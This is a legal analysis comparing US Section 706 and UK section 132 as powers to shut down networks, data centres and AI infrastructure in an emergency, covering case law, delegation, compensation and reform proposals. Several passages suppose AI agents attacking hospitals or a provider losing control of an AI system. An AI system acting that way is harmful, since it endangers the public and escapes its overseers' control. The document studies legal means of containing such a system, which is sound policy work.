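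### What counts as a "carrier" after the Sixth Circuit's ruling

Conaty's reading concerns a different subsection, (a), which lets the President give some messages priority during a war, but only with a "carrier subject to this chapter". Under the Act, a carrier is a common carrier, broadly a company that offers to carry messages for the public for payment. Emergency rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, rest partly on Section 606 and define the term in the same way, as "communications common carriage for hire".

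Telephone companies plainly qualify as common carriers. In his article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Conaty worries that internet providers might too, because the FCC has repeatedly tried to classify them that way. To keep the priority power from being used for censorship, he would add a free-speech protection like the one that already limits the FCC's regulation of radio.

A ruling in January 2025 removed much of the legal basis for that worry. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that broadband internet access is an information service and set aside the FCC's 2024 order classifying it as a telecommunications service. The Act treats a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services. The classification had kept changing because the Supreme Court left the choice to the FCC in 2005, but the Sixth Circuit decided the question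 without deferring to the agency. A future FCC could not easily change the classification again without a new statute or a Supreme Court decision.

Under subsection (a), the President therefore cannot treat a company as a carrier just because it sells home or mobile broadband. Many of these companies are still carriers for their telephone service, and some are for dedicated data lines they lease to businesses on common-carrier terms. If a data centre leased such a line, the President could give other messages priority over its traffic, but subsection (a) would not let him close the line.

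The ruling matters little for subsection (d), which does not mention carriers or telecommunications services. An information service still reaches its customers over wires, and the Act defines it as one offered "via telecommunications". The court decided only how the FCC may regulate the sale of internet access. The ruling leaves the President with fewer FCC rules to suspend and strengthens West's account of how the FCC may treat broadband, but it does not change the President's power to close or take over a wire facility.

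### What section 132 covers

The British definitions cover wire and radio together. Section 32 of the *Communications Act 2003* defines an electronic communications network as a system for conveying "signals of any description" by electrical, magnetic or electromagnetic energy, which includes copper wire, fibre and radio. The section also expressly includes a single transmitter. "Signals" include data of any kind, messages between machines, and signals that control equipment.

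The network also includes the equipment, switches, routers, "software and stored data" and other resources, such as passive parts of the network, that its provider uses to convey the signals. Software counts if it has been installed for that purpose and is available for use, even if it is not running at the time. The program that directs traffic through a router is therefore part of the network, but a program is not included merely because its output later crosses the network. An AI model would be part of the network only if the provider used it to move traffic, for example by choosing the routes.

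*Communications Act 2003, Section 132* (2003) applies to anyone who provides "an electronic communications network" and does not require the network to be open to the public. It can therefore cover a phone mast, a Wi-Fi router or a satellite terminal, regardless of how far away each can be detected. The minister would still have to show that closing them was necessary.

Under wording that dates from December 2020, an electronic communications service means internet access, telephone service using ordinary numbers, or any other service that consists of conveying signals or has that as its principal feature. A chatbot sends signals to its users, but they use it for the answers, so conveying signals is probably not its principal feature. The definition also excludes "content services", which supply material to be sent over a network or exercise editorial control over what it carries. A company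 that sells answers from an AI model looks more like a supplier of content than a carrier of signals, so the minister could not confidently treat the chatbot itself as a communications service.

"Associated facility" is the widest of the three terms. It means a facility, element or service that people use, or could use, with a network or communications service, to make the network possible or to support "other services provided by means of that network". The facility does not have to belong to the network's owner. Read literally, the definition could include a data centre, because data centres support websites, online banking and AI services that reach their users through the internet.

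The background suggests a narrower reading. The wording dates from changes in 2011 that implemented a revised European directive, which gave buildings, ducts, masts and street cabinets as examples. A network operator needs most of these to reach its customers. If every computer that supported an online service were an associated facility, section 132 could apply to nearly every business with a website, and it is hard to believe that Parliament intended this.

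The exclusion of content services appears only in the definition of a communications service, so a facility that supports content can still be an associated facility. European law had long treated the systems that unlock pay television as associated facilities. The minister therefore has a respectable argument that data centres qualify too, but he would have difficulty explaining the argument's limits.

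### One data centre under both laws

Suppose a company runs an AI model in its own data centre. It has laid its own fibre to two internet exchange points, keeps a satellite terminal on the roof as a backup, and sells no communications service to anyone. Suppose also that the relevant trigger has been met. An order might target any of the following.

| Part of the data centre | Section 706 | Section 132 |
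|---|---|---|
| Fibre links | Yes, under (d); very likely to hold | Yes; close to certain |
| Satellite terminal | Yes, under (c); very likely to hold | Yes; close to certain |
| Building | The rooms with network equipment, probably; the whole site, doubtful | Probably, if other firms' network equipment is inside; otherwise doubtful |
| Computers | Unlikely | Arguable, and easier if the company rents them out |
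| Model | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely |

The company's best argument would be that the fibre is a private line and not part of any public network. In the United States this would probably fail, because subsection (d) refers to "any" facility. Private wires were also part of the case for the 1942 amendment, when the House committee pointed to the thousands of miles of line that belonged to firms in other industries. A federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication § 47.202.1* describes the wartime power to suspend rules as covering telecommunications facilities "public or private". That regulation is about suspending rules, not closing facilities, so it supports reading subsection (d) to include private lines but does not settle the question.

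Under these triggers, a national emergency without a threat of war would allow the President to close the satellite terminal but not the fibre, which carries nearly all the traffic.

A British minister could have both links suspended through a direction that names them. Section 32 treats the company as the provider even if a contractor runs the links under the company's control, so Ofcom would address the direction to the company. The minister could also have the entitlement of the operators at the other end of the fibre restricted, so that they could no longer carry the data centre's traffic.

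It is less clear whether the President could close the data centre building itself. The President could certainly close a telephone exchange, which is a building full of switching equipment. The room where the fibre enters a data centre and meets the routers serves the same purpose, but the halls of computers beyond it do not. The President would have a better case for closing the whole site if it also housed an internet exchange point for other companies, but the company here uses its site almost entirely for computing.

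Government lawyers might reply that the computers are apparatus "incidental" to transmission, since they receive messages and send answers. This is plausible for a mail server, whose job is to store messages and pass them on, but in a computer that runs an AI model, the transmission is incidental to the computing. A Senate committee saw a similar limit, even though it accepted that the President could shut a network down. In a report that Opderbeck quotes, it doubted that he could direct a company outside the communications sector, such as an electricity generator, to protect its own networks.

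A large AI model usually runs on many machines at once, connected by cables inside the building. Those cables convey signals by wire, so the President might also try to close the internal network as a facility for wire communication. The company could object by citing the first section of the U.S. Congress' *Communications Act 1934* (1934), which describes the Act's purpose as regulating "interstate and foreign commerce in communication by wire and radio". Data passing between two racks in one hall is hard to describe as interstate commerce in communication, and if it qualified, the wiring of any office would too.

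The same argument is stronger in Britain. Section 32 covers signals that pass "between things", and neither it nor *Communications Act 2003, Section 132* requires a network to extend beyond one building. The cables and switches that join the machines form a transmission system in the ordinary sense. A minister could therefore argue that the company provides two networks, one to the outside world and one between its computers, and that he can have its entitlement to provide either suspended. A court might find this argument artificial, but it would have to read a limit into the definition to reject it.

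The minister could instead call the computers an associated facility. This argument would be easier to make against a cloud company that rents its machines to others, because such a company "makes associated facilities available" in the ordinary sense. The company in this example uses the machines itself, and could argue that it makes only the finished AI service available.

The model is a large file of numbers and the software that runs it. It is not a station, a device or a facility for wire communication, so the President could not use Section 706 to order the company to delete it or to stop using it on machines that remained lawfully open. Under section 132, the minister might argue that the model is a "service" that supports other services, because outside firms build applications that send it questions over the internet. That reading is barely possible, but it would also cover a weather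 forecast or a map that other websites rely on, and a court would probably require much clearer wording before treating those as part of the communications system.

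## How an order is given, ended and challenged

Once the conditions for a shutdown are met, either government can close a network before its owner has a chance to object. The two countries' rules differ more on lifting the order and compensating the owner.

### From the President to the network

After issuing the proclamation and deciding that a closure is necessary, the President can delegate the closing order. Subsection (a), as printed in the US Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, expressly lets him give priority orders through the FCC or anyone else he designates. Subsections (c) and (d) do not mention delegation, but a general statute, 3 U.S.C. 301, lets a President delegate functions to Senate-confirmed officials.

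By December 1941, according to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, Roosevelt had chosen the Defense Communications Board to exercise his powers over radio. Its five members included the chairman of the FCC and the officers in charge of Army and Navy communications. Truman abolished the board in 1947, and later Presidents gave parts of its work to the FCC and to a telecommunications office in the White House.

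The current delegate for Section 706 is the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office. Under the original text of *Executive Order 13618* (2012), the Director and the President's homeland security adviser could only monitor the use of Section 706 and recommend how the President should use it. *Executive Order 13961* (2020) rewrote section 2.3 of that order to give the Director the President's authority under subsections (a), (c), (d) and (e), but only if the President first makes the proclamations and findings that Section 706 requires. The President kept the authority under subsection (b), which concerns the armed forces.

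The Director therefore cannot begin a shutdown, but could choose which stations to close once the President has acted. Section 706 does not settle how specific the President's finding must be. He might declare it necessary to close whatever facilities an attacker is using and leave the Director to identify them. A company on the resulting list could argue that the President himself had to judge the closure of its facility necessary, so a careful White House would have him approve the list.

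The delegation still appears to be in force. The White House's *Executive Order 14146* (2025), which President Biden signed on his last full day in office, revoked much of the 2020 order but kept the section containing the delegation. Later that year, the White House's *Local Preparedness for Incidents* (2025) required the national security adviser to review both older orders, among other policies, within 180 days. A copy of the US Code certified in March 2026 still records the delegation, although the Code's notes can lag behind a new order.

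OSTP advises on policy and does not run networks, so its Director would probably turn to the FCC for a radio closure. The FCC's functions under the 2012 order include closing radio stations and reducing common carriers' services. The 2012 order does not specifically assign anyone the job of cutting a private fibre link. The Director could send that instruction straight to the link's owner, because Section 706 does not prescribe a form for orders or require advance notice or a hearing.

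An owner who "willfully" disobeyed would commit a crime. The ordinary maximum is still the year in prison and the small fines that Congress set in 1951, but a later general law on federal sentencing allows larger fines for offences that carry a year in prison. These can reach $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation, or more if the offender profited or caused a loss. Anyone who disobeys in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to twenty years in prison.

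Subsections (c) and (d) do not exempt owners from liability for obeying an order to close a network, although subsection (a) exempts carriers that give priority to the President's chosen messages. If a data centre obeyed a closure order and its customers sued for breach of contract, it would have to rely on the terms of the contract or on the general rule that excuses a party when the law forbids it to perform.

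### From the minister to the provider

Any Secretary of State can legally give a direction under section 132, because British law treats the office as a single one that several ministers hold. In practice, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose department has been responsible for telecoms since 2023, would probably give it.

Ofcom must comply with the minister's direction, but it has some control over the drafting. Under the *Communications Act 2003*, it gives the provider whatever direction it considers necessary to carry out the minister's. Ofcom's direction must specify the networks, services and facilities affected. The closure takes effect when Ofcom notifies the provider, unless the direction sets a later time. Ofcom can also attach conditions to protect the provider's customers. For example, it might delay a suspension by an hour so that a hospital could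 move its calls to another network.

Ofcom does not have to hear the provider before giving the direction. Afterwards it must, "as soon as practicable", let the provider describe the effects and propose a remedy. The provider might offer to disconnect the machines running the AI system if it could keep its other services online. Ofcom could modify the direction to allow this, but it would still have to carry out the minister's decision, so it could not cancel a closure by modifying the direction. The minister can at any time require Ofcom to revoke the direction. The provider has no right to a reply by a fixed date.

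The section does not require anyone to tell Parliament or the public about an order. By contrast, a minister who uses the general power in section 5 of the same Act to direct Ofcom must publish the direction unless doing so would harm national security or foreign relations. People would notice the closure of a mobile network, but an order restricting one data centre's fibre could stay secret for some time.

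Section 133, which follows it in *Powers to require suspension or restriction of a provider's entitlement*, makes it an offence to provide a network or service that a direction has suspended, or to break a restriction. The only penalty is a fine, though in England and Wales it now has no upper limit. Peter Gradwell, who ran an internet provider, told Harding in 2011 that if crowds were massing in London, many providers would happily contest such a fine in court. Relying on a fine is a weakness if a provider believes the government is suppressing protest, but it matters less if a provider has lost control of an AI system and wants help stopping it.

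Defying the suspension itself is a matter for the criminal courts, but breaking one of Ofcom's customer-protection conditions has civil consequences. Anyone who suffers loss as a result of the breach can sue the provider, which has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to comply. The Act also lets Ofcom impose its ordinary civil penalties for the breach, up to 10% of the turnover of the relevant business.

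### How long an order lasts

An American order closing wire facilities expires even if it has no end date. Under subsection (g), no action taken under subsection (d) can outlast the President's power, which lapses no later than six months after the war or threat of war ends.

This limit is weaker than it looks, because a threat of war can fade without anyone announcing its end. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), a case about the wartime removal of enemy nationals, the Supreme Court treated the end of a war as a political decision for the President and Congress. A court would probably be just as reluctant to declare that a threat had ended. If the President kept insisting that the threat remained, the six-month period would not begin.

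Subsection (c) sets no time limit on radio closures, and a President who relies on a national emergency can keep renewing that emergency every year.

In Britain, an Ofcom direction lasts indefinitely unless it provides otherwise, and section 132 does not require the minister to review whether the direction is still necessary. But once the danger had clearly passed, the provider could ask him to revoke it and challenge a refusal in court.

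### Why Congress probably cannot end an order by itself

On paper, Congress can end the wire power early by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and which, as the House Committee pointed out in 1941, "need not be sent to the President for his approval". A simple majority in each house would therefore be enough to overrule him.

The constitutionality of such a clause was already in doubt. Roosevelt had signed the Lend-Lease Act, one of the committee's models, because he needed it, but he told his Attorney General, Robert Jackson, in a private memorandum that he thought its version of the clause unconstitutional. Jackson published the memorandum in 1953.

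Thirty years later the Supreme Court largely agreed, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The immigration authorities had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House of Representatives reversed their decision using a veto power granted by statute. The Court held that the House could not do this alone. When Congress changes someone's legal rights or duties, both houses must pass the measure and present it to the President to sign or veto. Once Congress has delegated a power, it must abide by the delegation until it changes the law.

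A concurrent resolution under subsection (d) would meet the requirement of a vote in both houses but would still bypass the President. Within weeks of *Chadha*, the Court affirmed a ruling against a two-house veto over Federal Trade Commission rules. Congress responded in 1985 by replacing the concurrent resolution in the National Emergencies Act with a joint resolution, which goes to the President, but it never made the same change to Section 706.

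*Chadha* probably prevents Congress from ending the power by a resolution under subsection (d). Ending the power would also end the closures made under it, which would change the legal position of the President and of every affected company. Congress could argue that subsection (d) is different because the resolution sets the end date of a temporary power and does not overturn a particular decision, but the resolution would still have that legal effect.

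If a court struck down the clause that lets Congress end the wire power, the President would have more power than Congress intended in 1942. Under the Communications Act's separability clause, now 47 U.S.C. 608, the rest of the Act survives if a court strikes down one provision. The Supreme Court relied on a similar clause in *Chadha*. A company could argue that Congress would never have granted the wire power without a way to end it, but the separability clause makes that argument hard to win.

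Congress could still pass an ordinary law ending a closure. If the President vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each house to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds.

### Who pays

Section 706 provides "just compensation" when a government department uses or controls a facility, but not when one is closed. The 1941 House Committee report likewise describes the right as belonging to the owners of facilities "used or controlled". In 1951 the broadcasters asked Congress to compensate owners of closed equipment too, without success.

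Where compensation is due, the President decides the amount and certifies it to Congress, which must appropriate the money. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it and can sue for more. If the President certified $8 million for equipment whose owner claimed $12 million, the owner would receive $6 million and could sue for the remaining $6 million.

The owner of a closed facility could seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but the precedent is discouraging. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would be available for more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation, partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines. A network owner would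 have a better claim if officials took its routers away and kept them, since courts more readily treat a physical seizure as a taking.

In Britain, section 132 allows Ofcom to require the provider to compensate its customers, both for their losses and for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". The section does not entitle the provider or its customers to any payment from the government, though people sometimes assume that the state would pay. In Harding's article, for example, Gradwell said that the law required "compensatory payments for loss or damage" and asked whether the government would want to "foot the bill" for switching off the industry.

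Ofcom does not have to impose that condition. It would have good reason to do so if the provider's carelessness had caused the danger, but much less reason if the provider were the victim of an attack. A provider that received no compensation could argue under the Human Rights Act that the closure interfered disproportionately with its property. European human rights law does not guarantee compensation when a state restricts the use of property, but courts take the absence of any payment into account when deciding whether the restriction was fair.

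### Challenging an American order

The owner of a shut-down network would probably ask a federal district court for a temporary order restoring its links. A judge can decide such a request within hours, but is unlikely to grant it if the owner argues only that the President exaggerated the danger.

In *Dakota Central* (1919), South Dakota argued, among other things, that conditions had not justified President Wilson's takeover of telephone lines. The Supreme Court replied that the courts had no power to review how he had used his discretion. It took a similar view in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), about the closure of military bases. If a statute leaves a decision to the President's judgement, the courts do not review how well he exercised it.

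Despite that deference, a court can still decide what the statute means. It can ask whether the President issued the required proclamation, whether a computer hall is a "facility or station for wire communication", and whether "threat of war" can describe an attack involving no foreign state. In the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it. The AI company would therefore do better to argue that its computers fall outside Section 706 than that the emergency was not serious enough.

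The delegation to the OSTP Director may give the company another argument. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. The Act does not apply to the President, but an order signed by the Director might count as an agency's decision. The government would reply that the Director was using the President's own power, and some lower courts have agreed in other cases. The company could not sue for breach of the delegation order itself, because the order contains the usual clause denying anyone enforceable rights under it.

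The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs is the best recent guide to how the Court would read an old emergency statute. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" imports. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

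Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the Act's long list of presidential powers does not include tariffs or duties. No earlier President had used the Act to impose them. The Court did not decide whether the emergencies were genuine.

The majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that the executive has a power of vast economic or political importance. Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it as an additional ground and rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined, thought the power to regulate imports included tariffs and would not have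 applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

The tariff ruling would be little help to a company fighting the closure of one fibre link. The tariffs failed because the President had to infer a power that Congress had not mentioned, whereas Section 706 expressly refers to "the closing of any facility". The ruling would help much more against an order to close every internet provider in the country, because the economic effect would be enormous and the President would be relying on a statute written for telephone lines.

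Even then, a challenger would need more than the major questions doctrine, since only three justices in the majority relied on it. Subsection (d), like subsection (c), contrasts "any or all" with "any". This is modest evidence, but together with the 1941 committee's reference to "particular instances", it could persuade a court that the power does not extend to the whole internet.

### The First Amendment

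The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, so its importance would also depend on the size of the order. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped book sales, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to the books. The government would make the same argument for closing a data centre whose AI agents were attacking hospitals.

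A regional or national shutdown would restrict the speech of millions of people who had no part in the attack. The government would have to show at least that the closure served an important purpose and did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. An order aimed at particular opinions would face a much stricter test. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and deferred to the government's national security concerns. Congress passed that law after considering TikTok specifically, while a President using Section 706 would be relying on a general statute and perhaps only a few hours of evidence.

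### Challenging a British order

A British provider may be able to challenge an order by appealing to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for competition and telecoms cases, or by seeking judicial review in the High Court. In 2011, the culture department told Harding that an appeal to the tribunal was possible if a minister used the power inappropriately.

Under section 192 of the Communications Act, a person affected by a Secretary of State's direction to Ofcom under section 132 can appeal against it. Schedule 8 excludes some of Ofcom's decisions and some section 5 directions from appeal, but not a minister's section 132 direction. The provider would want to challenge the minister in any case, because Ofcom had no choice about whether to act.

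The grounds of appeal are narrower than when the department made its statement. The tribunal then decided telecoms appeals "on the merits", so it could ask whether the decision was right. Since the Digital Economy Act 2017, it has had to apply the same principles as a court hearing a judicial review, asking whether the minister acted within his powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision. The closure also stays in place during an appeal unless the provider obtains an interim order.

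The Human Rights Act makes the review more demanding, because a minister must not interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression or property. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkish authorities had violated freedom of expression by blocking all of Google Sites to cut off one website. A British provider could make the same objection if Ofcom suspended its entire network to stop one customer's AI agents.

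The lack of a prior hearing would be harder to challenge. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court quashed an order that had shut an Iranian bank out of the British financial system. Most of the justices held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order, although the statute did not require it. But section 132 expressly provides for a hearing afterwards, which suggests that Parliament considered the matter and chose to put speed first. The court's other objection may be more useful to a provider. A majority found it disproportionate to single out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed, and a provider could make the same argument if its competitors carried identical traffic.

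### What the VIP Communications case decided

The leading case on ministerial directions to Ofcom concerns section 5. It began with devices containing mobile SIM cards, which businesses used to route landline calls cheaply onto mobile networks. The devices also hid the caller's number and location from the network, which worried the security services. In July 2017 Ofcom announced that it would exempt one commercial type from licensing. The law required the exemption if the devices met certain conditions, and national security was not one of them. That September the security minister, acting for the Home Secretary, directed Ofcom not to exempt it.

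VIP Communications, a company already in liquidation, challenged the direction and won in the High Court in 2019 and the Court of Appeal in 2020. Both courts thought that a minister's power to direct how Ofcom should "carry out" its functions did not let the minister stop Ofcom from performing a statutory duty. Cochrane (2020) advised telecoms lawyers in *The Secretary of State’s power to issue directions to Ofcom* that the general power could not override Ofcom's duties without clear words in the statute.

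That is no longer the law, because the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the minister's appeal in *R (VIP Communications Ltd) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023). Monckton Chambers' *Use of telecoms equipment can be blocked to protect national security* (2023) reports that the court dismissed VIP's claim. Lord Richards wrote that Parliament had left national security to ministers because a regulator "is in no sense equipped" to take responsibility for it. He thought it implausible that Ofcom had to refuse an exemption that would harm regional cohesion but had to grant one that would endanger the country. He added that technology can change very quickly and that vital national interests may require a rapid response.

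A minister could not use section 5 to close a network, because subsection (4) forbids using it to suspend or restrict a provider's entitlement. The case still matters for section 132, because a provider would now struggle to argue that Ofcom's ordinary duties to consumers and competition allow Ofcom to resist a closure, particularly as section 132 expressly requires Ofcom to comply.

The ruling is a weaker guide to how closely a court would examine the minister's evidence, because VIP did not dispute the security concerns and the Supreme Court had only to decide what the statute allowed. In earlier litigation over the same devices, a High Court judge examined the evidence, partly in private, and gave some of her reasons in a confidential annex. She found that the government had justified its licensing requirement for one type of device but not for another. A provider challenging a closure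 might likewise win on part of the order without seeing all the evidence against it.

Lord Richards also noted that neither of the duties in the VIP case interfered with anyone's rights. Closing a network does, and courts expect clear words before they accept that Parliament authorised such interference. Section 132 clearly covers suspending a network, but it is much less clear whether a hall of computers is an "associated facility", so a company could still rely on this principle to contest that reading.

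The litigation lasted more than five years, so an interim order would matter far more than the final judgment to a provider facing a closure of days or weeks.

### The 2020 bill to limit Section 706

In 2020 Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill to restrict the American power. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from her office, says she was concerned that a President could order internet providers to shut down indefinitely. It says that although the internet is decentralised and has no single switch, such an order could still cut Americans off from it.

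Under the bill, the President could act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security. His order would have to be narrowly tailored and use the least restrictive means available. He would have to notify congressional leaders, senior officials and the FCC before acting or within 12 hours after, or the order would become void. It would also become void 48 hours after the notice unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party in each. Congressional leaders could agree to extend the 48 hours. The government would compensate providers and their customers.

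The bill's most important change was that a closure would have ended after at most 60 hours unless Congress approved it. Today a closure continues unless Congress can overcome a likely veto. Requiring approval would also have avoided most of the problem in *Chadha*, since a President would sign a resolution approving his own order.

The case for letting the power be used quickly goes back to 1941, when the House Committee expected that the military might have to close or control some facilities "without any delay whatsoever". Eshoo's office agreed that a President might one day need such authority, and the bill would have let him act first and explain later. But if an AI system were still attacking on the third day, or had disrupted the networks and transport that members of Congress rely on, the closure could lapse because members had not managed to vote. Requiring votes from the minority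 party would also let a small group end a closure that most of Congress supported.

A longer deadline would reduce that risk without restoring an open-ended power. The bill had not become law by December 2025, so Joyce, in JURIST, was still criticising the lack of any congressional check. The copy of the US Code certified in March 2026 lists no amendment to the section's wording since 1951.

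## How far the powers have been used

US presidents have invoked Section 706, but in no known case against the internet. British ministers have apparently never used section 132. Commentators often call both statutes untested, which is therefore only partly accurate.

| Power | Has a government invoked it? | Against the internet? | Has a court ruled on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 706(a): priority for messages | Yes, in the Second World War | No known case | Yes, but in a dispute over radio frequencies |
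| 706(c): radio | Yes, in the Second World War and the early Cold War | No known case | No known ruling on a closure |
| 706(d): wire | Yes, in an order of March 1942 | No known case | No known ruling on a closure |
| Section 132 | No known direction | No known case | No known ruling |

### Radio and telephones in the First World War

The clearest American example of a mass closure is older than Section 706. President Wilson's order of 6 April 1917 let the Navy take over the radio stations it needed and close the rest. Thousands of amateurs had to stop transmitting and receiving and take down their aerials. The government could find most of them easily because they held licences under the Radio Act of 1912. Wilson's order also relied on that Act, which makes it a precedent for the later radio power in Section 706(c).

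In 1918 the US government took over the telephone and telegraph lines under a separate joint resolution passed that July. Wilson put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge. Burleson left the companies' managers to run the lines, which stayed open.

Much of the litigation that followed was about money. In *Dakota Central* (1919), South Dakota tried to stop telephone companies from charging the rates that Burleson had set for calls within the state. The state's supreme court ruled in its favor, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision and refused to review Wilson's reasons for the takeover.

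The owners of undersea cables had a better argument on the facts, because the government took over their cables in November 1918, the month of the armistice, and they doubted that any military need remained. In *Commercial Cable v. Burleson*, which Conaty quotes in his article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the federal trial court in New York held that Congress had put the property at "the general disposal of the President", without any inquiry into his specific purposes. The government returned the cables before the Supreme Court could decide the appeal, and the Court ordered the case dismissed.

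Both cases are good evidence of how far courts defer to a President in wartime. They are much less useful for deciding what Section 706 covers, because neither involved a dispute over what counted as a telephone line.

### The orders of 1940 to 1947

Roosevelt was the first President to use the section itself. The notes in the US Code list five orders he issued between September 1940 and June 1942. The first created the Defense Communications Board, later called the Board of War Communications. Another, signed three days after Pearl Harbor, dealt with control of radio stations and priority of messages. The March 1942 order relied on the new power over wire communications.

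The FCC took most amateur stations off the air on 8 December 1941. Commercial broadcasters mostly kept transmitting, and the telephone companies went on running their own lines. In February 1947 President Truman revoked all five orders and transferred the board's property and records to the FCC.

These orders qualify what Conaty told GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, in April 2025. Asked whether any President had invoked the priority power in subsection (a), he said no, then allowed for "a few sporadic cases" since the First World War. An order in force for more than five years seems like more than a sporadic case, although the notes in the Code do not record how often the board used it.

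Section 706 has also been litigated. Conaty describes *Bendix Aviation* as one of the few decisions to address subsection (a) directly. The FCC had reassigned radio bands for defence purposes without the public notice and comment that the law normally requires, and the court rejected Bendix's objection. The case therefore supports a President who wants to act without that procedure. But it concerned who could use certain frequencies, and a company whose whole network had been closed would have more grounds to object.

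### Broadcast alerts in the Cold War

Congress passed the 1951 amendment so that enemy bombers could not navigate by American radio signals. Truman used it seven weeks after it became law, issuing an executive order that delegated authority to the FCC. According to the US Code, the order remained in force, with amendments, until 1969.

The resulting plan was called CONELRAD, short for "control of electromagnetic radiation". If bombers approached, most radio and television stations would go off the air. The rest would broadcast civil defence information on two shared frequencies, taking turns so that a pilot could not home in on any one transmitter. Stations practised this in national drills but never had to do it in a real attack. CONELRAD is the nearest thing to a national rehearsal of the power to close stations, although it involved a few thousand licensed stations whose operators knew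 in advance what to do.

In 1963 the US government replaced CONELRAD with the Emergency Broadcast System, which kept more stations on the air. Long-range missiles did not need radio stations to guide them, so silencing broadcasters had lost much of its military purpose, but the public still needed to be warned.

Section 706 still has a role in emergency alerts. *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, a training page from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, describes the section as the basis for rules on how radio, television and mobile companies deliver government warnings. It also says the section gives the President access to commercial communications during a public peril, disaster or other national emergency.

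The page conflates two subsections. Its title refers to the priority power in subsection (a), which requires a war, but its list of emergencies comes from subsection (c). In any case, sending an alert is close to the opposite of a shutdown, because the government needs working networks to do it.

### What the Bush administration's papers show

Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have kept secret draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, for a President to sign in a catastrophe. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) describes more than 500 pages about these orders that the George W. Bush Presidential Library released. The pages come from Bush administration reviews in 2004, 2006 and 2008. The library withheld another 6,000 pages because they are classified.

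At least one of the documents under review would have put Section 706 into effect, and it appears to predate the Bush administration. The papers suggest that officials then added three more documents on the same subject. One National Security Council official noted that the statute was "very broad" and covered more than the "common carriers" under the FCC's jurisdiction.

That note matches the text of subsection (d), which applies to "any" wire facility, whoever owns it. But it is a scribbled remark rather than a legal opinion, and it does not establish that the administration thought it could shut down the internet or planned to do so. The warning that a President might read "wire communication" to include the internet is the Brennan Center's own.

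The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Binder* (2022) gives some idea of the form the documents take. The library removed the drafts from this folder and left sheets listing what it had taken out. Most of the packages listed consist of a summary, a draft executive order and comments, and one has a draft proclamation instead of an order. The orders listed separately are at most four pages long.

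If the proclamation and the order were already written, the President could sign both within minutes. But the sheets do not give the subject of any draft, so they do not show whether the proclamation relates to communications.

According to the Brennan Center, no President has put any of these documents into effect. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024) also places Section 706 in the collection. It cites a Time magazine report that national security staff in Trump's first term tried to keep him from learning the full extent of the powers in it. If that is true, the power may have gone unused partly because officials kept quiet about it, which is a weak safeguard.

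### The "kill switch" dispute of 2009 to 2011

Between 2009 and 2011, Congress came closest to replacing Section 706 with a modern power. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (2011) traces the effort to the Cybersecurity Act of 2009. According to Newsmax, the bill's sponsors, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, proposed letting the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites.

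Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a more careful bill in June 2010. Under section 249, the President could declare a "national cyber emergency". A new federal cybersecurity director would then tell the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to carry out existing response plans. The director could order further emergency measures, but they had to be the "least disruptive means feasible".

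Lieberman and his committee's staff pointed to Section 706 in response to the charge that the bill was a kill switch. At the committee's hearing that June, the Department of Homeland Security helped their case by naming Section 706 among the powers a President would rely on during a cyber-attack.

Alan Paller, then director of research at the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, made the same argument from outside government in *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934*. In his view, the bill only authorised nationally coordinated filtering of the kind internet providers already did every day, while the existing law let a President shut networks down.

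Paller was right that the existing law was broader, but he quoted the wrong part of it. His extract from subsection (c) covers the President's power to suspend the FCC's rules for equipment that emits radiation, but ends before the words about closing stations. He also left out subsection (d), which covers wire. A reader who saw only his extract could reasonably doubt that the law contained a kill switch.

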